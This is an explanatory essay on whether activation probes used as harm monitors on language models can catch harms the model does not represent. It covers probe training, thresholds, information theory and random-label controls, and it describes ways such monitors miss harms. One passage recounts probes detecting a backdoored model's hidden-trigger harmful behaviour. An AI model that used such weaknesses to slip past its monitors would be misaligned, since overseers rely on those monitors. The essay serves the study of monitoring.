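# Can probes on a model's own activations detect harms the model does not represent?

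## What a probe is and what it means to represent a harm

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the text the network is processing. Developers of large language models use probes as monitors. While the model answers a user, a probe scores its activations for signs of harm, such as fraud or a request for help with a weapon. This adds very little computation because the model has to produce the activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a computational saving of six orders of magnitude compared with using a second language model for the same job. Whether a probe can detect a harm the model does not represent depends on whether the probe picks up a distinction the model already makes or learns the distinction from its own labelled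 examples.

Activations are lists of numbers. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, usually several thousand numbers long, for each token through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

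h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention + MLP,

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. By the middle layers the vector at one token carries traces of much of the text before it.

The backbone is the model whose activations a probe reads. It is frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the probe is being trained. In *Understanding Intermediate Layers using Linear Classifier Probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) stressed that they trained their probes "entirely independently of the model itself".

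Probing developed in both vision and language research. According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2022), linguists and language engineers had arrived at the idea by 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Others soon studied how much syntax a translation network learns without having it built in. Researchers took a high score to mean that the network stores the property in readable form, and a low score to mean that the property is missing or unusable. Most of Belinkov's survey gives reasons to doubt both inferences. It concludes that probing supports relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than another, but supports absolute claims poorly. Developers have since turned this diagnostic tool into a safety monitor, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes, and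 the same doubts apply to that use.

### Training a linear probe

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, and their method is a good one to follow.

They began with labelled texts written by GPT-4o. When they asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the label could be guessed from certain words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. They removed ambiguous cases and those a classifier could label by counting words such as "minor" or "trivial".

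Next they ran each text through the backbone, Llama-3.3-70B, and stored the activations at layer 31 of 80, which they chose by cross-validation. This gives one vector per token, but the probe needs one score per text, so they had to pool across tokens. The simplest method is to take the mean over all tokens. Using only the last token consistently did badly. Using the highest-scoring token worked when the stakes were clear from a few specific words. The mean and two kinds of weighted average worked best.

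A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the pooled vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. A sigmoid function converts the result into a probability p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the examples, where y is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) applies such probes to the action records of AI agents, with some common refinements. It rescales each coordinate first, penalises large weights, and balances the classes so that a big dataset does not dominate a small one. A cruder method uses no optimisation and sets w to the mean activation of the harmful texts minus the mean of the harmless ones.

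The last steps are to choose a threshold above which the monitor raises a flag and to test on data from a different source. McKenzie and colleagues tested on medical notes, tool-use records, mental-health posts and red-teaming prompts, none of which closely resembled the synthetic training texts. Adding as few as 32 examples from the target setting noticeably improved the probe.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

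Suppose a probe gives four harmful messages the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Pairing each harmful message with each harmless one gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The harmful message scores higher in 17 of them, since 0.9 and 0.8 are each higher than all five harmless scores, 0.6 is higher than four, and 0.3 is higher than three. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the fraction of pairs in which the harmful message scores higher, here 17/20 = 0.85. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

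The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. At a threshold of 0.5, this probe catches three of the four harmful messages and flags one in five harmless messages, a false-alarm rate of 20%. At 0.75, it flags no harmless messages but catches only two of the harmful ones.

The gap between the two measures matters in practice because harmful messages are rare. One of the McKenzie probes averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on development data, yet at a false-alarm rate of 1% the best language-model monitor caught 55% of high-stakes cases and the best probe only 43%. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a probe with those rates would find 43 of the 100 harmful messages among 100,000 and raise about a thousand false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that a threshold set on one dataset fails on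 another, and that on an independent set of prompts its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful.

### Four meanings of "represent"

A new kind of fraud might appear after the backbone was trained. For example, phone makers might introduce a digital identity wallet that lets the owner lend a verified identity to another phone for a day, for instance so that a relative can collect a parcel. Fraudsters then write to people in the name of their bank. They say that the account will freeze within the hour, and that the customer must pay a small fee and lend the identity to the bank's "verification desk". The fraudsters' aim is to take out loans with the identity. The backbone's training data contains many examples of impersonation, urgency and requests for payment, but none of lending an identity.

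When people say a model represents a harm such as fraud, they can mean at least four different things, and whether a probe can detect an unrepresented harm depends on which one they mean.

In the weakest sense, a model represents a harm if the label is recoverable from its activations, meaning that some function, however complicated, predicts the label better than chance. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, states the condition as positive mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z) > 0, where R is the internal state, z is the property, and H measures uncertainty. Very little fails this test because, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task if the activations preserve the whole input. A probe is itself a function of the activations, so it cannot detect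 a harm that is unrepresented in this sense. But if a well-informed person could spot a fraud from the text, the model will almost always represent it in this sense.

A stronger meaning is that the harm is linearly decodable from few labels, so that a single direction w, fitted on a modest number of examples, sorts new ones correctly. This draws on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. It also matters how much the new examples differ from the training data. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, calls decodability weak if the probe works on data like its training data, and strong if the same probe still works after someone deliberately alters the inputs on which the property depends.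 If the lending fraud is not linearly decodable from fifty labels, a linear probe with fifty labels will by definition miss it, but one with five thousand labels, or a nonlinear probe, may catch it. Under this meaning, whether the model represents the harm depends partly on the developer's budget, though it should be a fact about the model.

Third, to represent a harm can mean to use it. Yetman's full account requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and that the internal state helps cause that behaviour. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but a traveller who navigates by the map doesn't use that information, so the map represents streets and not ink. Harding (2023) made a similar proposal earlier, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*.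 Researchers test for use by intervening. In amnesic probing, they remove the probe's direction from the activation, replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The studies Belinkov reviews had mixed results. One intervention along a probe's direction improved a model's grammar, but another group found that removing highly decodable properties need not hurt the model much. A null result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since it may keep a second copy elsewhere. A probe can therefore detect a harm that the model does not represent in this sense. This is fine for a monitor because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a safety filter has to find the information but does not have to show that the model acts on it.

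Finally, a probe can detect what a model is unable to state, at least for facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters), sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and compared how well different scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones. A linear probe on hidden states beat every score based on the model's output probabilities, including the model's own judgement of whether an answer was true. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers kept the test facts out of the probe's training data, so the probe could not have learned the answers from its labels.

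The hard case, which falls between decodability and use, is the absent concept, a distinction the backbone never learned, so no feature of its activations tracks it across new cases. Only experiments can show whether the lending fraud is an absent concept or whether the backbone represents it by combining related ideas, such as handing over a password.

### Three ways to miss a harm

When a monitor misses the lending fraud, the simplest explanation is that nobody trained a probe for it. Belinkov notes that someone must choose the property to probe for in advance, and a developer cannot label examples of a fraud that nobody has seen. In this case the underlying model may be adequate, and training a probe on a few dozen labelled messages may be enough to catch the fraud.

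If the backbone does not represent the concept, more labels may help much less. The probe can only weight the features that exist, and none of them separates lending an identity to a cousin from lending it to a stranger posing as a bank. A developer may then need to change the backbone or use a reader that adds small trainable matrices to its layers.

The concept can also be present but entangled, meaning that its direction overlaps with that of something else. Klein (2026) gives an example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones, and let N be 1 for texts with some attribute that tends to come with harm, such as urgency, and 0 for the rest. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. Both rank every harmful text above every harmless one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But suppose α is 0.9 and the developer tunes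 the second probe's threshold on urgent frauds, which score 1.9, and calm harmless messages, which score 0. With the threshold at the midpoint, 0.95, a calm fraud scores 1 and an urgent but honest message from a bank scores 0.9, so a little noise is enough to miss the fraud and flag the bank's message. Klein found the same effect in real probes for the sentiment of restaurant service. In one of the two models tested, rewriting only the sentence about the food moved the scores of probes with statistically equal accuracy by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service.

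Neither a missed message nor a low probe score on a test set shows which of these went wrong. Barez and colleagues say that a probe's poor performance does not justify concluding that the model doesn't encode the information.

### Revealing or learning

On one account, a probe reveals what the model already represents. On this view, a network that predicts human text well has had to track who is deceiving whom, so it has already formed the relevant directions, and the labels only identify them. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) states that safety-relevant information "already lives in LLM hidden states, organized in linearly separable ...". Its evidence is weaker than this claim, because its probes have 12.6 million parameters, far more than a linear probe needs, and may compute much of the distinction themselves. Gekhman and colleagues offer better support, as does a 2024 experiment by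 MacDiarmid and colleagues, recounted by Barez and colleagues, on a model with a hidden trigger that switches it to harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. That direction picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, though the examples used to find it included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. They suspected that triggered and untriggered cases lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

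On the rival account, the probe learns the task from its labels. Activations hold thousands of general-purpose features, for topic, tone, speaker, grammar and other things, and a classifier with enough labels can combine them to draw almost any distinction, whether or not the model ever drew it. Hewitt and Liang asked in 2019 whether a representation encodes a structure or the probe has "just learned the task", and they devised tests with random labels to tell the two apart. Klein's results give this account some recent support. In ordinary product reviews, writing in the first person is almost unrelated to whether the writer is unhappy. When Klein selected training reviews so that the two went together 90% of the time, the probes for negative sentiment began to respond to "I" and "my". When the training reviews kept the two apart, the systematic response mostly vanished. The model supplying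 the activations was the same throughout, so the probes' reliance on these words came from the labelled data.

For a harm like the lending fraud, the two accounts lead to different predictions. If probes reveal what the backbone already represents, a probe trained on older frauds should carry over to new ones wherever the backbone represents the deceit, and no number of labels will help much where it doesn't. If probes learn the concept from labels, labels can make up for a concept the backbone lacks, but a probe trained on older frauds will detect only the features it saw in them. We can test these predictions on a message from a later version of the scam, in which the fraudsters have dropped the deadline and the fee and politely ask the customer to lend the bank an identity for the afternoon.

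## What theory says a probe can add

Measuring how much information a model's activations hold about a harm would not help choose between the two accounts, because information theory already implies the same result for every harm and nearly every model.

### Activations hold the same information as the text

The standard measure is mutual information, the quantity in Yetman's condition for representation. If half the messages in a set are fraudulent, the label Y has an entropy H(Y) of 1 bit. If the text X always determines whether a message is fraudulent, the remaining uncertainty H(Y|X) is 0, and the mutual information I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is 1 bit.

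A frozen model computes its activations from the text by a fixed rule, R = f(X). The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that no such rule can add information about the label:

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Anyone who has the text can run the model on it, so any prediction from the activations is also a prediction from the text. Mutual information measures how much someone could learn about the label if they already knew exactly how labels depend on texts, so the knowledge of fraud stored in the model's weights would not help them.

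Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that activations hold no less information either. They assumed that two different sentences never produce the same vectors. This is a mild assumption, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, and even vectors drawn at random would coincide with probability zero. If it holds, some function g recovers the sentence from its activations, and applying the inequality twice gives

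I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; f(X)) ≥ I(Y; g(f(X))) = I(Y; X).

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal. The proof concerns BERT, an early language model, but doesn't rely on anything specific to it. However, it ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A monitor may also read only some of the activations, and in a model that processes text from left to right, the vector at an early token does not depend on the words that follow.

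Asking whether the activations contain the information is therefore uninformative. Even a network with random weights would have activations that contain whatever information the text contains about the lending fraud, provided that different texts still gave different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that Hewitt and Liang had posed a false dichotomy between a probe revealing a structure and a probe learning the task, and recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex. H(Y) minus any probe's average log loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

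Their own experiment showed that the argument leaves out how hard the information is to extract. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from BERT's vectors and from fastText's, which are fixed for each word whatever its context. By the theorem, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information as fastText's, because they determine the word. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. With finite training data, the probes could not extract all the information. The researchers called for a proper measure of "ease of extraction" but left it to others to develop one.

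### Information that a particular reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an intercepted message in cipher. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who cannot do the computation. They therefore define information relative to a class V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader f turns an input x into probabilities for the label. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any reader in the class can reach:

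H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the readers see no input and can only make a constant guess. The V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it expresses linear decodability in bits.

A small example shows how mutual information and V-information can differ. Suppose each message names bank A or bank B as its sender and links to the site of A or B, with all four combinations equally common. A message is fraudulent when the sender and the link do not match. The activations contain two numbers, one for the sender and one for the link, each 0 for A and 1 for B. Together these numbers determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But fraud is equally common for either sender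 and for either link, so the best linear probe gives every message a probability of one half, and the V-information is 0. If a layer of the backbone compares the two banks and writes the result into the activations as a third number, the V-information for the same class of probes rises to 1 bit.

Computation can thus create usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. A backbone can contribute this usable information to a monitor. But Xu and colleagues prove that if the input is statistically independent of the label, the V-information is zero for every class of readers.

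They also show that one can estimate V-information from samples. With N examples, and log-probabilities between −B and B, the estimate lies within

4ℛ_N + 2B√(2 log(1/δ)/N)

of the true value with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here ℛ_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can fit random noise on N examples, so richer classes of probe need more data. The guarantee is weak at the sizes common in monitoring. With B = 5, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, the second term alone comes to about 1.1 bits, more than the whole entropy of a yes-or-no label.

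### Information beyond a baseline

A developer who already has a text classifier will want to know what the activations add to it, but subtracting the classifier's score from the probe's can mislead. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Such ambiguity is rare, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a probe on the word alone, even though the representation contains exactly the information the word lacks.

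Their remedy is to train one probe on the baseline B joined to the representation R, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in performance estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R).

The case study applied linear probes to two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, with each model's context-free word vectors as the baseline. For coarse parts of speech, the usual subtraction gave 0.20 bits beyond the baseline for ELMo's first contextual layer and 0.16 for its second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, ordinary probing had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word faded, and that the information that depends on context stayed accessible in much deeper layers.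 Conditional probing did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

For a harm monitor, the baseline would be the features of a text classifier trained on the same labels. An activation probe could score lower than that classifier overall but still catch frauds that the classifier misses. The two together would then do better than either alone.

### Information from a limited number of labels

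V-information describes the best probe in a class, which a developer with fifty labelled messages may never find. Hewitt and colleagues note that it does not measure how many examples the probe needs. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, build the supply of examples into the definition. Their reader begins with a prior belief about its parameters θ, updates it on a labelled dataset d_N, and then predicts new labels both with and without the activations. The Bayesian mutual information is

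I_θ(R → Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | R, d_N),

where each H_θ is the average log loss of the reader's predictions on cases that occur with their true frequencies.

Unlike the other measures, Bayesian mutual information can be negative. Suppose half of all messages are fraudulent and urgency is unrelated to fraud, but a reader starts out believing that two thirds of urgent messages and one third of calm ones are fraudulent. If the reader ignores urgency and gives every message a one-half probability of fraud, the average log loss is 1 bit per message. If the reader uses urgency, the loss rises to ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3, or about 1.085 bits. Urgency therefore has a Bayesian mutual information of about −0.085 bits with fraud for this reader, though enough labelled messages would correct the belief.

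As the dataset grows without limit, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information if the reader's possible beliefs include the truth, and V-information if they do not (both under technical conditions). The main interest is how quickly it rises. Probes were trained on datasets ranging from a single example to a full annotated corpus, in four languages. On English grammatical relations, the vectors of BERT and two similar models had negative information when there were few labels, because the probes overfitted their many dimensions, while fastText's simpler vectors were already useful. With more labels, ALBERT, one of the BERT-like models, had the most information in English.

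They also gave each word a random vector, which identifies the word but encodes nothing else about it. Probes on these vectors needed far more examples to learn, but in English part-of-speech tagging they eventually came close to fastText. There, labels largely made up for structure that the representation lacked, as the learning account predicts. Other measures of how much a probe has to learn from labels include description length, which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels, and Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random labels.

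### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A classical counting argument shows how much a linear probe can learn from its labels alone. There are 2^p ways to label p points as positive or negative, and Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, asked how many of them a linear boundary can produce. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019) give a short derivation of the answer in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*.

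A probe without a bias has a boundary that passes through the origin. Suppose such probes label p points in n dimensions, and the points are in general position, meaning that any n of them are linearly independent. Let C(n, p) be the number of different labellings these probes can produce. Now suppose we add one more point.

Take any labelling of the old points. If a boundary that produces it can also pass through the new point, tilting the boundary slightly one way or the other puts the new point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. If no such boundary passes through the new point, that point can lie on only one side, and the labelling extends in one way. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(n − 1, p) of the old labellings extend in two ways. Hence

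C(n, p + 1) = C(n, p) + C(n − 1, p).

A single point can take either label, so C(n, 1) = 2. The solution is

C(n, p) = 2 × Σ (p − 1 choose i), with i running from 0 to n − 1.

A bias acts like one more coordinate that equals 1 for every point. In the example of the two banks, two numbers and a bias make n = 3, and the four kinds of message make p = 4. By the formula, a linear probe can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two are "flag the mismatches" and "flag the matches".

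When p is at most n, the sum contains every term of the expansion of 2^(p−1), so C(n, p) = 2^p and the probe can fit every labelling. When p = 2n, the sum contains half of the terms, which by symmetry add up to half of the total, so the probe can fit half of the labellings. For activations of 4,096 dimensions, a common size, the bias makes n = 4,097. A linear probe can then fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,194. The share it can fit falls sharply around 8,194 points, from about 98% at 8,000 to about 1% at 8,400.

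If someone labelled 4,000 messages by tossing a coin, a linear probe could still fit the labels perfectly. At this scale, only performance on new cases, not training accuracy, can prove anything about the backbone or the harm.

Real activations do not fill their space evenly, which lowers the 50% point. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, prove that it is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any non-negligible part of the data spans. If the activations lay in a flat 300-dimensional subspace, the 50% point would fall to 602 examples for a probe with a bias. Requiring the probe to treat paraphrases alike also lowers it, but by less. Suppose each message comes with a paraphrase whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the original, and both must get the same label. For a probe without a bias, Rotondo and colleagues' approximation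 for randomly placed pairs then gives a 50% point of about 5,800 pairs.

### Why a few labels can be enough

Cover also asked when the training data determine the label of a new point. With fewer than 4,097 training messages in general position, they never do, because some probe that fits them perfectly will flag the new message and another will clear it. Häberle and Bölcskei restate the general result for random labellings in many dimensions. If β is the number of training points per dimension, nearly all new points are undetermined up to β = 2, and beyond that the undetermined share is 1/(β − 1). With 4,097 adjustable numbers, a developer would need about 12,300 examples to determine the labels of half of the new cases and about 45,000 for nine-tenths.

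Yet probes often work with far fewer examples. McKenzie and colleagues' probe for high-stakes messages improved noticeably with 32 examples from a new setting. Cover notes that his calculation leaves out the possibility that patterns of the same category may cluster together, and the fact that training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the categories. If the backbone already puts most frauds in one region and most honest messages in another, a boundary midway between them will usually classify the next message correctly too.

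Fifty yes-or-no labels carry at most fifty bits, far too few to specify 4,097 arbitrary weights. If a probe trained on them does well on new messages, then roughly speaking, most of its success comes from the arrangement of the activations and the training method's bias toward simple boundaries. But the backbone may have arranged the messages by urgency, in which case the probe will appear to detect fraud only as long as new frauds are also urgent.

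### A new boundary over old features

Suppose, as an approximation, that an activation vector is a sum of features:

h = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + ε.

Each f_i(x) is the strength of some feature of the text x, such as urgency, and v_i is its direction. These directions can overlap, since models seem to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). The remainder ε varies from text to text in a way that has nothing to do with the harm. The probe's score is then

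w·h + b = f₁(x)(w·v₁) + f₂(x)(w·v₂) + … + w·ε + b.

Training the probe changes the coefficients w·v_i and leaves the features as they are.

This is often enough to detect something new. A probe trained on older frauds may miss the polite version of the lending fraud, but with some labelled examples of it, the probe can learn to detect it by combining features the backbone already has. Suppose the backbone has no concept of lending fraud but has a feature A for handing over a means of access and a feature I for a sender who claims to speak for an institution, each 0 or 1. The probe can learn the score A + I − 1.5, which is positive only when both features are present. It then flags the polite request from someone claiming to be the bank, but not the cousin's request to borrow the identity or the bank's ordinary newsletter.

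Suppose the fraudster now poses as the cousin and asks for the identity to be sent to a phone number, while the cousin's real number appears earlier in the conversation. The fraudulent and honest requests differ only in whether the two numbers match. If no feature of the backbone tracks that comparison, all the f_i(x) have the same values in both cases, and the scores differ only through w·ε. The probe can use these accidental differences to fit thousands of training labels, as the counting result shows. On new messages the differences are unrelated to the fraud, so the probe separates the two kinds of request no better than chance. More labels will not help a linear probe. A nonlinear probe might compute the comparison itself, since the activations still determine both numbers, but it would need enough examples to learn how, and the concept would then be represented in the probe rather than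 the backbone.

These theorems hold whether or not a model has a particular feature, so they don't show which features a given model has. A language model may well compare phone numbers across a conversation, because copying a number correctly is useful for predicting text. It may also have a general feature for a stranger who wants to act in someone else's name. If it does, a handful of labels would be enough to train a probe that detects even the fraudster who poses as the cousin.

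## Tests with random labels and untrained networks

Researchers can estimate how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself by training it on random labels or on activations from an untrained network with random weights. In both tests, the network cannot have learned what the probe is trained to predict. If the probe does almost as well in either test, its original score is poor evidence that the model represents the property.

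### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang designed their test for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the vector of each word in a sentence and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely. Every occurrence of the word then had that tag, in both the training and test sentences. If "bank" drew "adverb", the right answer for "bank" was always "adverb". The probe had to memorise these pairings word by word, and could do so only if it could tell from a vector which word it was reading. They defined

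selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first contextual layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer probe, which adds a hidden layer of 1,000 nonlinear units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The multilayer probe was therefore much better at memorising random tags, though it barely improved on the real task. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, it scored slightly higher with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

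Cutting the probe's hidden layer to 10 units left tagging accuracy at 97.2% but lowered control accuracy to 80.6%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help. Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares the model to a camera. A network can learn to classify the camera's pictures, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to classify images.

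Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task is too unlike language. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess for unseen words. So the test measures how well a probe memorises words, and a probe that memorises poorly could still learn a general rule from its labels.

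*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy depends only on the probe. Its method, which uses a trained prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on random tags. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had indicated the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own results show that control accuracy also depends on the representation. Their linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer but 65.2% on its second, where the identity of the word is harder to decode.

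Researchers still use control tasks, but they have to choose what to assign the random labels to. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will restore the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this shuffled control in all 50 cases, which shows that they had learned more than position. Their average lead in AUROC was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

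### The cost of learning the labels

Selectivity changes a great deal with the size and training of the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort needed to achieve a probe's accuracy. In their setup, Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the true label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the total must also include the bits needed for him to get one.

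In the online code, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. She and Bob both train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

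Suppose Alice has 1,000 yes-or-no fraud labels. Encoding the first 100 takes 100 bits. If a probe trained on them gives the true label a probability of 0.9 for each remaining message, each of those labels takes 0.152 bits and the total is about 237 bits. A probe on another network might need 500 labels to reach the same level, and give each label a probability of one half until then. The total would be about 576 bits, although both probes end up equally accurate.

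The variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and training finds a distribution β that minimises

KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(label | activations)].

The first term is the length of the probe's description, which is short when the weights need little precision. The second is the length of the labels' description given the probe. The particular method Voita and Titov used also removes units that the probe doesn't need.

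"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" repeated the part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the online code was much longer for random tags (302 kilobits) than for real ones (173 kilobits). On the first contextual layer, the code was 515 kilobits for random tags and 96 for real ones. Pruning the probes trained on that layer left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags.

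Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in all the layers above them. These are the results for the first contextual layer, with online code lengths in kilobits:

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Code, trained | Code, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 |
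| Named entities | 95.0% | 93.5% | 27 | 35 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 |

For parts of speech, accuracy differs by only two percentage points between the trained and random networks, but the code for the random network is about 50% longer. Description length can be misleading, though. When the task is to identify phrases that refer to the same thing, the second layer's variational code is longer for the trained network (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3), even though the trained network's probe is more accurate.

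### Why untrained networks score well

According to Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that probes on untrained recurrent networks tagged parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on trained ones, with a clear gap only when the probes had less training data. Hewitt and Liang also found similar accuracies when they compared ELMo with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe scored 96.3% on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, and a multilayer probe scored 97.1% and 97.0%. But the linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. This suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words.

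*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on 247 tasks in 42 languages. A typical task is to give the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday". Each probe had 2,000 training sentences. The average accuracy was 90.4% on the trained model, 73.5% when the word vectors were trained but the layers above them were random, and 67.0% when both were random. Always choosing the most common label gave 41.0%.

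The researchers then masked the words around the target or shuffled the sentence. This changed the random models' average scores by less than one point but lowered the trained model's scores much more. A random network's activations evidently still identify the input word, and the probe learns which label usually goes with that word. The gap between trained and random models was far larger here than in the earlier studies, probably in part because the training sets were small, so the probe could memorise fewer words, and because the study included words like "read" whose label depends on context.

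If a probe can score well by memorising words, the test set may be at fault. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, 2023) examined 17 datasets and counted the test items that a probe could solve by remembering the same item from training. They found that these made up 97.1% of test items in a standard part-of-speech dataset, 70.5% in one of the named-entity datasets and only 3.4% in a dataset of relations between nouns.

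They removed these items and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. On the part-of-speech dataset, a multilayer probe's score fell from about 97% to 84.3% on trained BERT and from about 83% to 48.8% on the copy. The scores before the removal are inferred from the declines they report. Scores fell more on the random copies than on the trained models in 11 of the 17 datasets.

Some of this widening follows from the method, which removes exactly the items that a memorising probe gets right. In the part-of-speech dataset, only about 1,600 of 56,684 items remained. Even so, the probe on trained BERT lost far less, so it must have used something besides memorised words. Training also did not give a clear advantage on every task. When a linear probe had to decide whether two words were grammatically linked, it scored 64.5% on trained BERT and 63.1% on the copy, even after the removal.

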